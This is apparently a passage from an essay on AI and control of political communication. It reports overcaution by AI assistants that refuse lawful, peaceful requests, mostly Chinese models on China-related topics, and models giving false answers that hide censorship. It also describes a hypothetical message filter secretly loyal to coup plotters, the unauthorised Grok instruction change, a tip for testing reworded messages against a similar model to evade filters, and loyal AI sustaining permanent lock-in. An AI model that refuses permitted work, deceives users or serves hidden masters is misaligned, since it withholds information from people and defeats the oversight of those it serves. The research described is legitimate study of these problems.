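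On the night of a coup, a message filter secretly loyal to the plotters could hold back messages between commanders loyal to the government while letting the plotters' messages through, which the plotters in Turkey in 2016 could not do. Several operators might buy the filter, test it and run it for years without finding a fault. With exclusive access to a powerful model, one faction could also search officers' messages for signs of who was undecided. This would be valuable if coups depend on what officers expect of one another.

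Some of this would need much less capable AI than the coups Davidson and colleagues describe. Current models can sort messages, but no machine can yet replace an army, so a ruler might be able to do without most censors long before doing without soldiers. People would still have to arrest those whose messages the software flags, and repair the cables and power supplies it depends on.

It is also unclear how much censors' ability to refuse orders constrains rulers today. Chinese companies fill thousands of reviewing jobs at low pay, so ordinary censorship does not seem to lack willing workers. Refusal probably matters more when the order is extraordinary, such as disconnecting the president or hiding a massacre in the censor's own city, so software that never refuses would be most useful to a ruler in those cases.

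### Errors, suppliers, codes and rival AI

The false alarms make it risky to remove human reviewers entirely. Without them, a system might cut off the ruler's own commanders, who also discuss where crowds are gathering. Flags are more often correct during an uprising, because more messages matter to the censor. If the daily number rises from 10,000 to a million, a model with the lower false-alarm rate is right about 91 per cent of the time when it flags something, up from 9 per cent. But it also misses 10,000 of those messages instead of 100, and its detection rate may fall when the ruler most needs it, because people under pressure will change how they write.

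Many rulers also depend on foreign suppliers. Amnesty International's *Mass surveillance and censorship machine* (2025) traces Pakistan's firewall and interception systems to companies in Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, China, Canada and the United States. The Canadian company Sandvine ended its contract in 2023 under pressure from American sanctions. Geedge began work in Pakistan the same year and built on the equipment Sandvine had left, so the filtering continued and Pakistan came to depend on a new supplier.

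That supplier has considerable power over its clients. Geedge's staff in China manage the systems remotely, and users' data from client countries reached students at MESA Lab, according to Global Voices. The company also used licensing software to limit how long clients had access. A president who relies on such a system to replace disloyal engineers at home would be trusting engineers in another country, whose government might prefer a rival.

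People can also hide their meaning in coded speech. If two friends agree in person that "grandmother is better" means the army has changed sides, no model can work this out from those words alone. But a code can gather a crowd only if thousands of people understand it and know that the others do too. By then, a censor can learn it from the same posts they did and add it to the model's instructions. Codes therefore protect small conspiracies better than mass movements, unless new ones spread faster than the censor can update the system.

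Some languages offer similar protection for now. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because companies have little to gain from such small markets. The Chinese state is funding work to close this gap. In 2023, the education ministry set up a national laboratory in Beijing that is developing models in all four languages. The laboratory also aims to build a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion across text, pictures and video. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch invited bids to move a Tibetan model onto servers with Huawei chips. The laboratory's platform is still a goal, and companies continue to advertise for reviewers who read Tibetan and Uyghur.

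The ruler's opponents can use AI as well. If each rewording of a call to action has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 versions will. But sending them all would give the censor up to 100 warnings, so it would be much safer for an organiser to test them privately on a similar model and send only the version that passes. Leaks help with this, and Ablove and colleagues hope their analysis of Geedge's code will help people who build tools to get around such filters.

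Rival AI also matters inside the state. Davidson and colleagues consider a coup much more likely if one project is far ahead of the others, because courts, parliaments and other companies would have no comparable AI to help them detect a plot. They still see a serious risk when several companies have similar models, since an executive or a senior official could misuse any one of them. In communication, a censor at the exchange would have an advantage over an opposition group with the same model, because the censor can run it on everyone's messages and the group can run it only on the messages it receives.

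## AI assistants as gatekeepers of political information

An AI assistant is a service built on a language model that answers questions, writes, summarises or acts for a user. The company behind it can interfere earlier than a censor who sorts messages, who has to wait until somebody writes one. If the organiser asks an assistant to draft a leaflet calling people to the town hall on Saturday and it declines, the organiser can still write the leaflet alone, but some people in that position won't bother. If a resident then asks another assistant what is on in town that day, and the answer lists a flower market and a football match but not the town hall gathering, the resident won't know there is anything else to look for.

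Social media platforms mostly decide whether other people's posts can circulate, while an assistant's owner decides what the system will produce for each request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that this extends control to tasks such as organising, drafting and translating, which post moderation never reached. This control is also harder to see. Researchers could count the posts that China's censors removed, but only the person who asked sees an assistant's refusal. Researchers can send test requests, though these would miss a limit that applied only to users in one city or in the week before an election.

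Omissions are even harder to notice. A blocked website usually produces an error, but a censored assistant usually still replies, as Pan and Xu (2026) note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The reply may be an apology, an excuse or false information.

### Where an owner can set limits

An assistant's owner can shape its answers in at least five places. The first is the training data, because a model learns little about subjects missing from that data. The second is later training, in which people or other models rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. If the raters mark down every answer that helps someone organise a protest, the model will tend to decline such requests.

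The other three work while the assistant is running. The owner can place instructions, often called a system prompt, before each conversation, and users normally cannot see them. When an assistant searches the web, its owner can choose which sites it reads and quotes. A separate filter can also check the finished answer and withhold it. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that certain questions made Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of subject, after which the whole conversation disappeared from the user's history.

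| Place | Rough time needed to change it | Does it remain in a downloaded copy of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | Yes |
| Later training | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | Minutes | No |
| Search sources | Minutes | No |
| Output filter | Minutes | No |

The last column matters for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run a copy. Someone who runs their own copy avoids the developer's filter and hidden instructions, but the copy still contains whatever the developer trained into the model.

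Outsiders can also influence some of these chokepoints. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots pass on material from sanctioned Russian state media. Readers can therefore receive that material without visiting the outlets.

### The same request about China, a democracy or an invented town

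Liu and colleagues tested which political requests ten models refuse. Four of the models came from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two were small open-weight models, one from each country.

The researchers wrote 216 political requests on 18 subjects, such as pension reform and online speech rules. All were in the voice of an ordinary citizen and concerned lawful, peaceful activity. They varied in three ways:

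- **Place.** The request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the names of two cities and the word for the government changed, so a request about pensions might name Chengdu and Xi'an in one version and Paris and Toulouse in another.
- **Collective-action potential.** Half the requests asked for help organising other people, for example in a petition, a boycott or a one-day strike. The rest asked for help with research or writing that the citizen would do alone.
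- **Political direction.** The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy.

| Requests, in English | Refused by the four Chinese models | Refused by the four American models |
|---|---|---|
| About China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| About a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| About an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Help organising others | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Help with solitary research or writing | 32.6% | 0.5% |

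The place a request concerned had the largest effect on refusals. The Chinese models were about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request about China than one about a foreign democracy. They refused requests about invented places about as often as those about foreign ones, so place names in general do not explain the difference. Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and referred the user to official channels.

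The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 27.1 percentage points when a request had the potential to lead to collective action, compared with 15.0 points when it opposed the government. The models refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 41.7 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in the posts that Chinese censors removed. A general tendency to refuse requests about organising cannot explain much of the effect, because requests for help organising something apolitical, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 points.

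A refusal rate of 41.7 per cent is still high for criticism that does not call for action. The models could apparently distinguish such criticism from calls to act. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, three did so without refusing and correctly labelled 95.2 per cent of such criticism as non-mobilising. Developers may make their models refuse more than necessary because a forbidden answer could harm the developers far more than an unhelpful one.

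Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the models a poor tool for rulers, who learn about grievances by tolerating some criticism. That seems only partly right, because the company still receives the requests it refuses, and a government with access to its records could learn of a grievance without anyone else reading about it.

The researchers repeated the test in Chinese. The effect of collective-action potential was almost the same, at 29.2 points, while the effect of place fell to about 20 points. The models also deflected more often, for instance by heavily qualifying their answers or recommending official channels without openly refusing. Deflections made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, so counting only refusals would make the Chinese answers look more helpful than they were.

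### What the comparison between countries can show

The evidence for an overall difference between Chinese and American developers is much weaker. Liu and colleagues matched 58 requests that would serve authoritarian aims, such as manipulating an election, with 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.243).

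The researchers calculated that figure by relabelling the eight models as Chinese or American in all 70 possible ways. About a quarter of the relabellings produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. The difference also depended heavily on which models they included, falling to −0.9 points without GPT-4o and Gemini. With only eight models, however, such a test could easily miss a real difference.

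The design also cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because changing the city names shows only that a model treats China differently, not why. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* that a developer's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation policies at once, and outsiders can rarely separate these.

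The American models also refused far more often when a request concerned China, which is a further reason for caution. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other countries. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about places that restrict speech and 14 per cent of those about places that permit it. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws did not apply.

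Gemini 3 Pro, for example, declined to produce a protest flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused. Some replies cited a general rule against criticising named leaders, yet the same models produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III. The Board could not determine whether the difference came from training data, attempts to make models safe, deliberate restrictions or some mixture of these.

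Part of this pattern could come from caution about users' safety rather than sympathy for the government. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited the legal and physical risks. That may be sensible advice for one person, but if millions of people receive it separately, each also has more reason to expect the others to stay home.

### Refusals and false answers about Chinese politics

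Pan and Xu tested models with questions instead of requests for help. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered protests, dissidents and subjects that China had blocked on Wikipedia, as well as 30 less sensitive topics.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, both at about 8 per cent, were within the foreign range.

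Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, others left out the main point, and a few were made up. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

A false answer gives the user much less reason to suspect censorship than a refusal does. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an assistant is censored. Suppose also that a censored assistant behaves like DeepSeek, while an uncensored one refuses 2.8 per cent of such questions and gets 10 per cent completely wrong. By Bayes' rule,

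*P*(censored | refusal) = (0.1 × 0.36) / (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.028) ≈ 0.59

*P*(censored | false answer) = (0.1 × 0.22) / (0.1 × 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.10) ≈ 0.20

The user would also have to recognise that the answer was false. Pan and Xu expect censorship to do the most harm to people who know little about a subject and ask out of curiosity, because a well-informed person who asks about Liu Xiaobo is probably testing the system.

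China's rules are a plausible cause of the refusals. Since August 2023, they have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibited content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before release. The regulator also audits how models handle politically sensitive questions.

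Pan and Xu checked several other explanations. If Chinese training text were the main cause, each model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than where the model came from. If Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive topics, but the gap there was much smaller. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect. But it also came out of a university, and the effects of timing and origin can't be separated from a single case. Pan and Xu accept that their study does not establish a causal link.

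### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models made by companies it does not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese-language part of a public collection of web text, which developers use for training, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the collection.

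Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent. Only 12 per cent of all matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, but Waight and colleagues found signs that their models were trained on text from state media. When the researchers supplied the first ten words of distinctive state media phrases, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly.

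To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on different sets of Chinese documents. Once it had been trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were, almost 80 per cent of the time, more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. With ten times as many scripted articles, the model's answer to whether China is an autocracy changed from yes to a claim that China is a democracy.

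The effect also appears in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance.

Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and other differences between countries could contribute to it. Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can remove state media from the training data and compare the results. The evidence on China is stronger because the researchers could find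 state media text in public training data and test its effect directly.

State media could influence AI models without any government approaching an AI company, because they often publish without a paywall, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers or block the programs that collect training data. The influence seems to have been accidental so far, but governments that read these results may now publish with future models in mind.

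### The change to Grok's instructions

An owner can change an assistant much faster than a government can fill the web with articles. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on the social network X. Many of the users had asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball.

The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early on 14 May. The company said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, had broken internal policies. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) stresses that Musk had promoted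 the conspiracy theory himself. That makes people suspicious, but it does not show that he ordered the change.

The episode shows that one person with access could change the political content of a widely used assistant overnight. People noticed within hours because the change was clumsy and Grok's replies on X were public. An instruction that affected only private answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

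In a similar incident in February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI manager said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

Publishing the instructions has only partly helped outsiders. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. Outsiders could see that xAI had recently added a line to the published instructions encouraging politically incorrect claims, and that it then removed the line. But the company blamed the posts on a separate software update that had been active for 16 hours. If that is correct, the published instructions did not include everything that was shaping Grok's answers.

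Governments can also pressure owners without changing any instructions themselves. An American executive order of July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate certain ideas about race and gender. Mitra and colleagues regard the order as an attempt to impose the administration's ideology. It gives companies a financial reason to change their public assistants but does not require them to.

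### Errors that nobody ordered

Assistants also distort political information without being told to. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC, covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the assistants' answers to news questions in 14 languages.

Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants. Missing, misleading or incorrect sources were a serious problem in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent had major factual errors. Library Learning Space reports that 76 per cent of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers,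 the other three averaged roughly 35 per cent.

An answer could be correct and still credit the wrong newspaper, so these numbers do not show that nearly half of the answers were false. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, which gives them a reason to publicise the failures. Even so, bad sourcing matters for political information because it stops readers from checking a claim, although many would not check anyway. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a figure that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

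Results had improved somewhat since a smaller BBC study in February 2025. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) describes how a Polish readership research organisation repeated the work and presented similar results in January 2026. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports a smaller test, in which a journalism professor asked seven chatbots for the day's main news in Québec every day for a month. Only 311 of the 839 links they supplied led to an article. Companies have since released newer models, and the EBU was still citing its October 2025 figures in July 2026, so it is unclear how much better current assistants are.

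Ordinary errors also make deliberate ones easier to deny. If a fifth of news answers contain a major mistake, an owner who has distorted an answer about an election can plausibly blame the technology. Someone would have to compare many answers to find out whether the mistakes favour one side.

### How much power one owner has

Few people rely on AI assistants for news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* found that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 2025 edition reported 7 per cent overall and 15 per cent among people under 25. These figures don't cover other uses, such as explaining a law or drafting a complaint, which also give the assistant's owner some political influence.

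A handful of companies serve most users. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT in October 2025, and Google claimed 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app the same month. Meta claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant in May 2025. These company figures are about a year old and cover different periods. They also count many people more than once, so they cannot be converted into market shares.

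Counting brands can make the market look more competitive than it is. Microsoft's Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, so a limit that OpenAI trained into a model could affect both Copilot and ChatGPT, and switching between them would not give a user an independent source of information. Some people get AI answers without choosing an assistant, because Google decides which searches receive them. Markowska cites expert estimates that about 20 per cent of searches do on average, and nearly 50 per cent for some subjects.

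China has many AI services, but they all answer to the same regulator. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with it, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. China has also blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. Switching between services can still help users a little, since refusal rates in Pan and Xu's test ranged from 10 to 60 per cent.

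Switching limits an owner's power much more where people can choose freely. Someone whose assistant refuses to draft a leaflet can try another within a minute, use a search engine or write it without help. An owner whose assistant refuses too often will lose customers. But people switch only if they notice a problem, so omissions drive away fewer customers than refusals do. The resident who was told about the flower market, for example, has no reason to switch.

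Users can keep running an open-weight model they have downloaded, whatever its owner later decides, because the company cannot recall the copies. Others can also retrain the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Most users lack the expertise and computing power to do this themselves, so those who used the new version had to trust Perplexity's choices instead of DeepSeek's.

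Copies of a model can also spread the original's limits to people who have never heard of its developer. Several of the best-known open-weight models are Chinese, and foreign companies build products on them. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who got the same refusal from a travel app built on such a model would probably think the app was broken.

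## How control of communication reinforces itself, and whether it could become permanent

An AI model's limits can spread from one app to another without further effort by the company that set them. Control of communication can also grow because holding a chokepoint changes how users, opponents and lawmakers act. When their responses strengthen the holder's position, they form a feedback loop that makes the holder harder to remove. The long-run worry is lock-in, in which some feature of society, such as who rules, becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

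### Users follow users

People choose a messaging service largely because the people they want to reach already use it. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled products of this kind, which become more attractive with each new user. Suppose an independent service is worth 5 points to a user and a controlled one is worth 3, and each fellow user adds 0.01. If the services have *n*(I) and *n*(C) users, a newcomer picks the controlled one when

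3 + 0.01*n*(C) > 5 + 0.01*n*(I), which means *n*(C) − *n*(I) > 200

Once the controlled service leads by more than 200 users, every later newcomer joins it, even though they would all be better off if everyone used the independent one.

If everybody had these tastes, the controlled service would never get its first user without help. Arthur therefore assumed two kinds of people with opposite tastes, who arrive in random order. Suppose half the newcomers value the controlled service at 5 and the independent one at 3, perhaps because they need the controlled one for work. At first every newcomer joins the service they like better, so the lead drifts up and down at random. Eventually one service gets more than 200 users ahead, and from then on every newcomer joins it, including those who would have preferred the other.

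If neither service has a head start, each has an even chance of winning, and one wins after about 40,000 newcomers on average. If the state signs up 100 people for the controlled service at the beginning, that service's chance of winning rises to about 75 per cent. A government can also change the values. If it slows the independent service enough to reduce its value from 5 to 4, the controlled service needs a lead of only 100. If the value falls below 3, the controlled service needs no lead.

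The model leaves out several things that help an independent service survive. People in the model use only one service, never switch, and care more about the total number of users than about whether their own friends are there. But dissidents who all stay on the independent service lose little when strangers move elsewhere.

### Russia's state-backed messenger

The Russian company VK launched a test version of the messaging app Max in March 2025. Later that year, President Putin signed a law creating a national messaging service, and from 1 September sellers had to install Max on every new device, according to Kommersant's *Max в третьем квартале заработал 700 млн рублей* (2026). Vedomosti's *В Max зарегистрировались 85 млн пользователей* (2026) reports that users can display their passport and driving licence in the app, and that over 40,000 shops had adopted its digital ID to check customers'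 ages. In the example, Max is worth 3 points before any friends join, and these features raise that number. Meanwhile, Russia's restrictions on WhatsApp and Telegram made those rivals less valuable.

The research company Mediascope estimates how many Russians over 12 open each service on an average day. Vedomosti published the December and March estimates in *Max стал вторым по размеру аудитории мессенджером в России* (2026) and the April estimates in *Max в апреле стал крупнейшим мессенджером по суточному охвату в России* (2026).

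| Daily users, in millions | Max | Telegram | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 42 | 74.3 | about 70 |
| March 2026 | 61.5 | 72.2 | 30.3 |
| April 2026 | 68 | 50.3 | 29.8 |

By June, Telegram's daily audience had fallen to 35.4 million, while Max had 69 million, according to Vedomosti's *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026).

Restrictions on WhatsApp and Telegram probably did more for Max's growth than Max's own attraction, at least at first. WhatsApp lost more than half its daily users between December and March, the period in which Russia blocked it, while Telegram lost only 3 per cent. In April, after the regulator had stepped up restrictions on Telegram, Telegram lost about 22 million daily users and Max gained 6.5 million. If people had joined Max mainly because others were already there, both rivals should have lost users at the same time.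 The two effects are hard to separate, because each person a block drives to Max also makes it more useful to their friends.

The move is also less final than in Arthur's model. In April, the monthly audiences of the three services added up to 245 million in a country of about 146 million people, which means many Russians were using more than one. *Max и Telegram стали крупнейшими источниками публикаций в соцмедиа* (Сергеева, 2026) reports that Max and Telegram together still produced almost half of Russian social media posts in September.

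VK's own figures are higher. Kommersant's *VK впервые раскрыла финансовые показатели «Макса»* (2026) gives 140 million registrations and 90 million daily users. These counts include children and people abroad, whom Mediascope leaves out. Also, someone who registers to show a driving licence may rarely send a message.

Advertisers can strengthen the loop, since they follow users and their money attracts writers, who bring more readers. The number of advertising posts on Max doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to 1.95 million, according to Kommersant's *Объем рекламы в «Максе» в третьем квартале вырос до 1,95 млн постов* (2026). But the state was also pushing advertisers. In March, Russia's competition authority said that advertising on restricted services such as Telegram appeared to break the law, and it later said it would not penalise advertisers before the end of the year.

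Rutube, an earlier Russian substitute for YouTube, did much worse. *Aplicația de mesagerie MAX, alternativa rusească la WhatsApp*, a report from the Spanish news agency EFE in Income Magazine, calls Rutube a complete failure. For most of Rutube's existence, Russians could watch YouTube without interference. This suggests that promoting a controlled service achieves little while the independent one still works well, though the comparison is rough because people need their friends to be on a messenger much more than on a video site.

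### Better targeting from observed traffic

A controller who can see who writes to whom, and how people respond to interference, can better choose whom to target next. If better targeting keeps the controller in power, the controller collects more data.

The best evidence for this loop comes from China, though it concerns surveillance in general more than the monitoring of messages. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the new systems arrested more political activists and spent more on public security, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that officials who can identify their opponents no longer need to keep everyone content.

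Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested more of the loop in *AI-tocracy*, using data on unrest and government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local unrest led Chinese officials to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new products, including commercial ones, so the purchases helped to fund better tools of control. Because the study covers facial recognition, it does not establish that reading messages has the same effect.

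Max could supply data of this kind. UA.News' *Russia claimed to have attracted 140 million users* cites the Russian internet activist Mikhail Klimarev, who says the app's privacy policy allows the company to pass data to the security service, the police and the tax authority on request. The Ukrainian outlet also reports that since late September the policy has covered which posts users view and how they react to them. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so its media have reasons to present Max in the worst light. The claims also concern what the company may collect and share, and don't show that anyone has used the data to find an opponent.

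### Why opponents struggle to remove the controller

Many people have to act together to remove a controller, and they may need the controlled channel to coordinate. King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors heavily targeted criticism of the censors themselves. This censorship makes it harder for people to discover how many others object.

This loop has often failed when anger was widespread. In 2024, Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh cut off the internet during student-led protests and arrested protesters, as Freedom House's *Bangladesh* recounts, but the protesters still forced her from office that August. Nepal's government fell within days of blocking social media. The loop probably works better against small groups that are just starting to organise. Such groups seldom leave a record when they fail, so researchers see more of the loop's failures than its successes.

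### Writing the rules

Governments that control communication can pass laws that extend it. Freedom House describes several steps Russia took after publishing its list of services, including Max, to keep open during shutdowns. In November 2025, new rules named "external information influences" as a threat and authorised the regulator to censor in response. In February 2026, a law empowered the security service to shut down the internet whenever the president decreed it. In March, the authorities reportedly told internet providers to deny access to people using VPNs.

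Kyrgyzstan shows how a temporary rule can last. In July 2025, its president ordered all internet providers to send their international traffic through ElKat, a newly nationalised company, for one year. When the year ended, the authorities proposed extending the monopoly.

Rules can also reward people for accepting control. Max offers a verification mark to channels with at least 10,000 subscribers, but their owners must first register with Roskomnadzor, according to rb.ru's *Количество пользователей MAX достигло 107 млн с момента запуска в 2025-м* (2026). Channel owners who want readers to trust them therefore have a reason to identify themselves to the censor.

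Governments clearly make such rules, but it is less clear how much their control of communication helps them do so, because Putin could already get laws through parliament before Max existed. Control probably matters more where a government still faces independent courts or competitive elections. A company that controls a channel can rewrite its own terms of service, but to change the law it has to persuade or pay someone else.

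### The experiment with Beijing students

People may stop seeking information they have never had. Censorship then becomes easier to maintain, because few people try to get around it. Chen and Yang designed an experiment to separate a lack of access from a lack of interest, and found that free access alone did not lead students to read sensitive news.

About 1,800 university students in Beijing took part in the experiment. Some received no help, some received a free tool for getting past the filters, and others received the tool and temporary encouragement to use it. The encouragement included quizzes with small rewards, and students could find the answers on blocked foreign news sites.

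Nearly half the students who got the tool without encouragement never used it. The encouraged students learned about events that Chinese media had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. Many of them kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. A fairly small push could therefore weaken this loop.

The students also passed on some of what they learned to their roommates, but not enough for the news to keep spreading. If each reader led an average of 0.2 other people to become readers, for example, a thousand initial readers would produce 200 more, who would produce 40 more, and so on, for a total of 1,000/(1 − 0.2) = 1,250. The number would keep growing only if each reader brought in an average of at least one more. Chen and Yang fitted a model to their own data and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens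 gained access to the uncensored internet.

The students in Chen and Yang's experiment attended elite universities during a fairly calm period. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, far more people sought blocked information without any encouragement. The experiment measured students' beliefs and intentions, and none of the students started a movement. Still, it is the strongest evidence for any of these loops, because it assigned access and encouragement at random.

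### "Epistemic interference"

None of this makes control permanent by itself. The Soviet Union censored its press for about seventy years, then largely stopped within five years. Several researchers argue that advanced AI could remove the causes that have brought such systems to an end.

In *Extreme power concentration*, an introductory article for 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes three routes by which AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions. They could seize institutions with AI's help, or become rich enough to bypass them. The third route is "epistemic interference", which erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests.

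Hadshar suggests four possible causes of this erosion. AI companies and governments could keep their work secret, and change could become too fast for people to follow without the best AI. AI advisers could favour the companies that made them, and powerful people could use AI to run highly personalised persuasion campaigns. The biased adviser is a chokepoint in the sense used here, because it alters what its user learns. Rapid change differs because it could confuse people even if nobody interfered with their messages.

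She expects the three routes to reinforce one another. People who cannot tell what is going on are less able to stop others from gathering wealth or seizing an institution, and those who gain wealth or an institution also gain more control over information. She thinks epistemic interference on its own would probably not produce extreme concentration of power.

This part of her argument is also the least developed, as she acknowledges. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the introduction, Hadshar wrote that she found "surprisingly little analysis" of how such interference could happen concretely. She still suspects that it could have an early point of no return, because people who lose the ability to make sense of events may lose every later contest too. The experiments with biased writing assistants and the tests of political refusals provide some of the missing detail, but they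 measure changes in texts and opinions. Nobody has measured whether such changes help anyone gain power.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepted that people have feared misinformation from every new medium, and that AI could instead make facts easier to check. Her worry depends on people coming to use AI as an intermediary between themselves and the world. She especially worries about journalists and courts, because they check power more directly than the general public does. This focus makes the danger easier to study, since researchers could examine which AI systems a few hundred newsrooms and courts rely on.

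### Institutions run by AI

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider a much longer period. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Their argument has three steps.

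1. **Preserving the goal.** The founders train AI systems to understand exactly what they want, then store many copies in different places. Computers can repair random errors by comparing copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of a particular error, the chance that at least two have it is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that most have it is about 0.001 per cent.
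2. **Carrying it out.** AI systems do all the institution's work, so it does not depend on people who might want something else. If a system's goals could have shifted over time, the institution starts up an original copy and asks it to judge.
3. **Preventing disruption.** If the institution already has unchallenged economic and military power, it can afford enough loyal AI to watch everyone else and stop them from building a rival.

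Finnveden and colleagues regard the first and third steps as solid but are less sure of the second, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Comparing copies would not help, because if the founders give the system a slightly wrong goal, every copy will have the same mistake. The researchers also stress that they are arguing only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will probably build one.

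They then go through the reasons governments have fallen in the past and how each might stop applying. A world government would have no foreign rivals to invade it or set an attractive example. AI systems need not die, as human leaders do. New technologies have favoured new groups, but this matters less if one group is already far ahead. AI built to obey would not rebel or stand aside, as soldiers and officials have done. An unpublished analysis they cite estimates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and a ruler would have to remove several of these causes at once to stay in power permanently.

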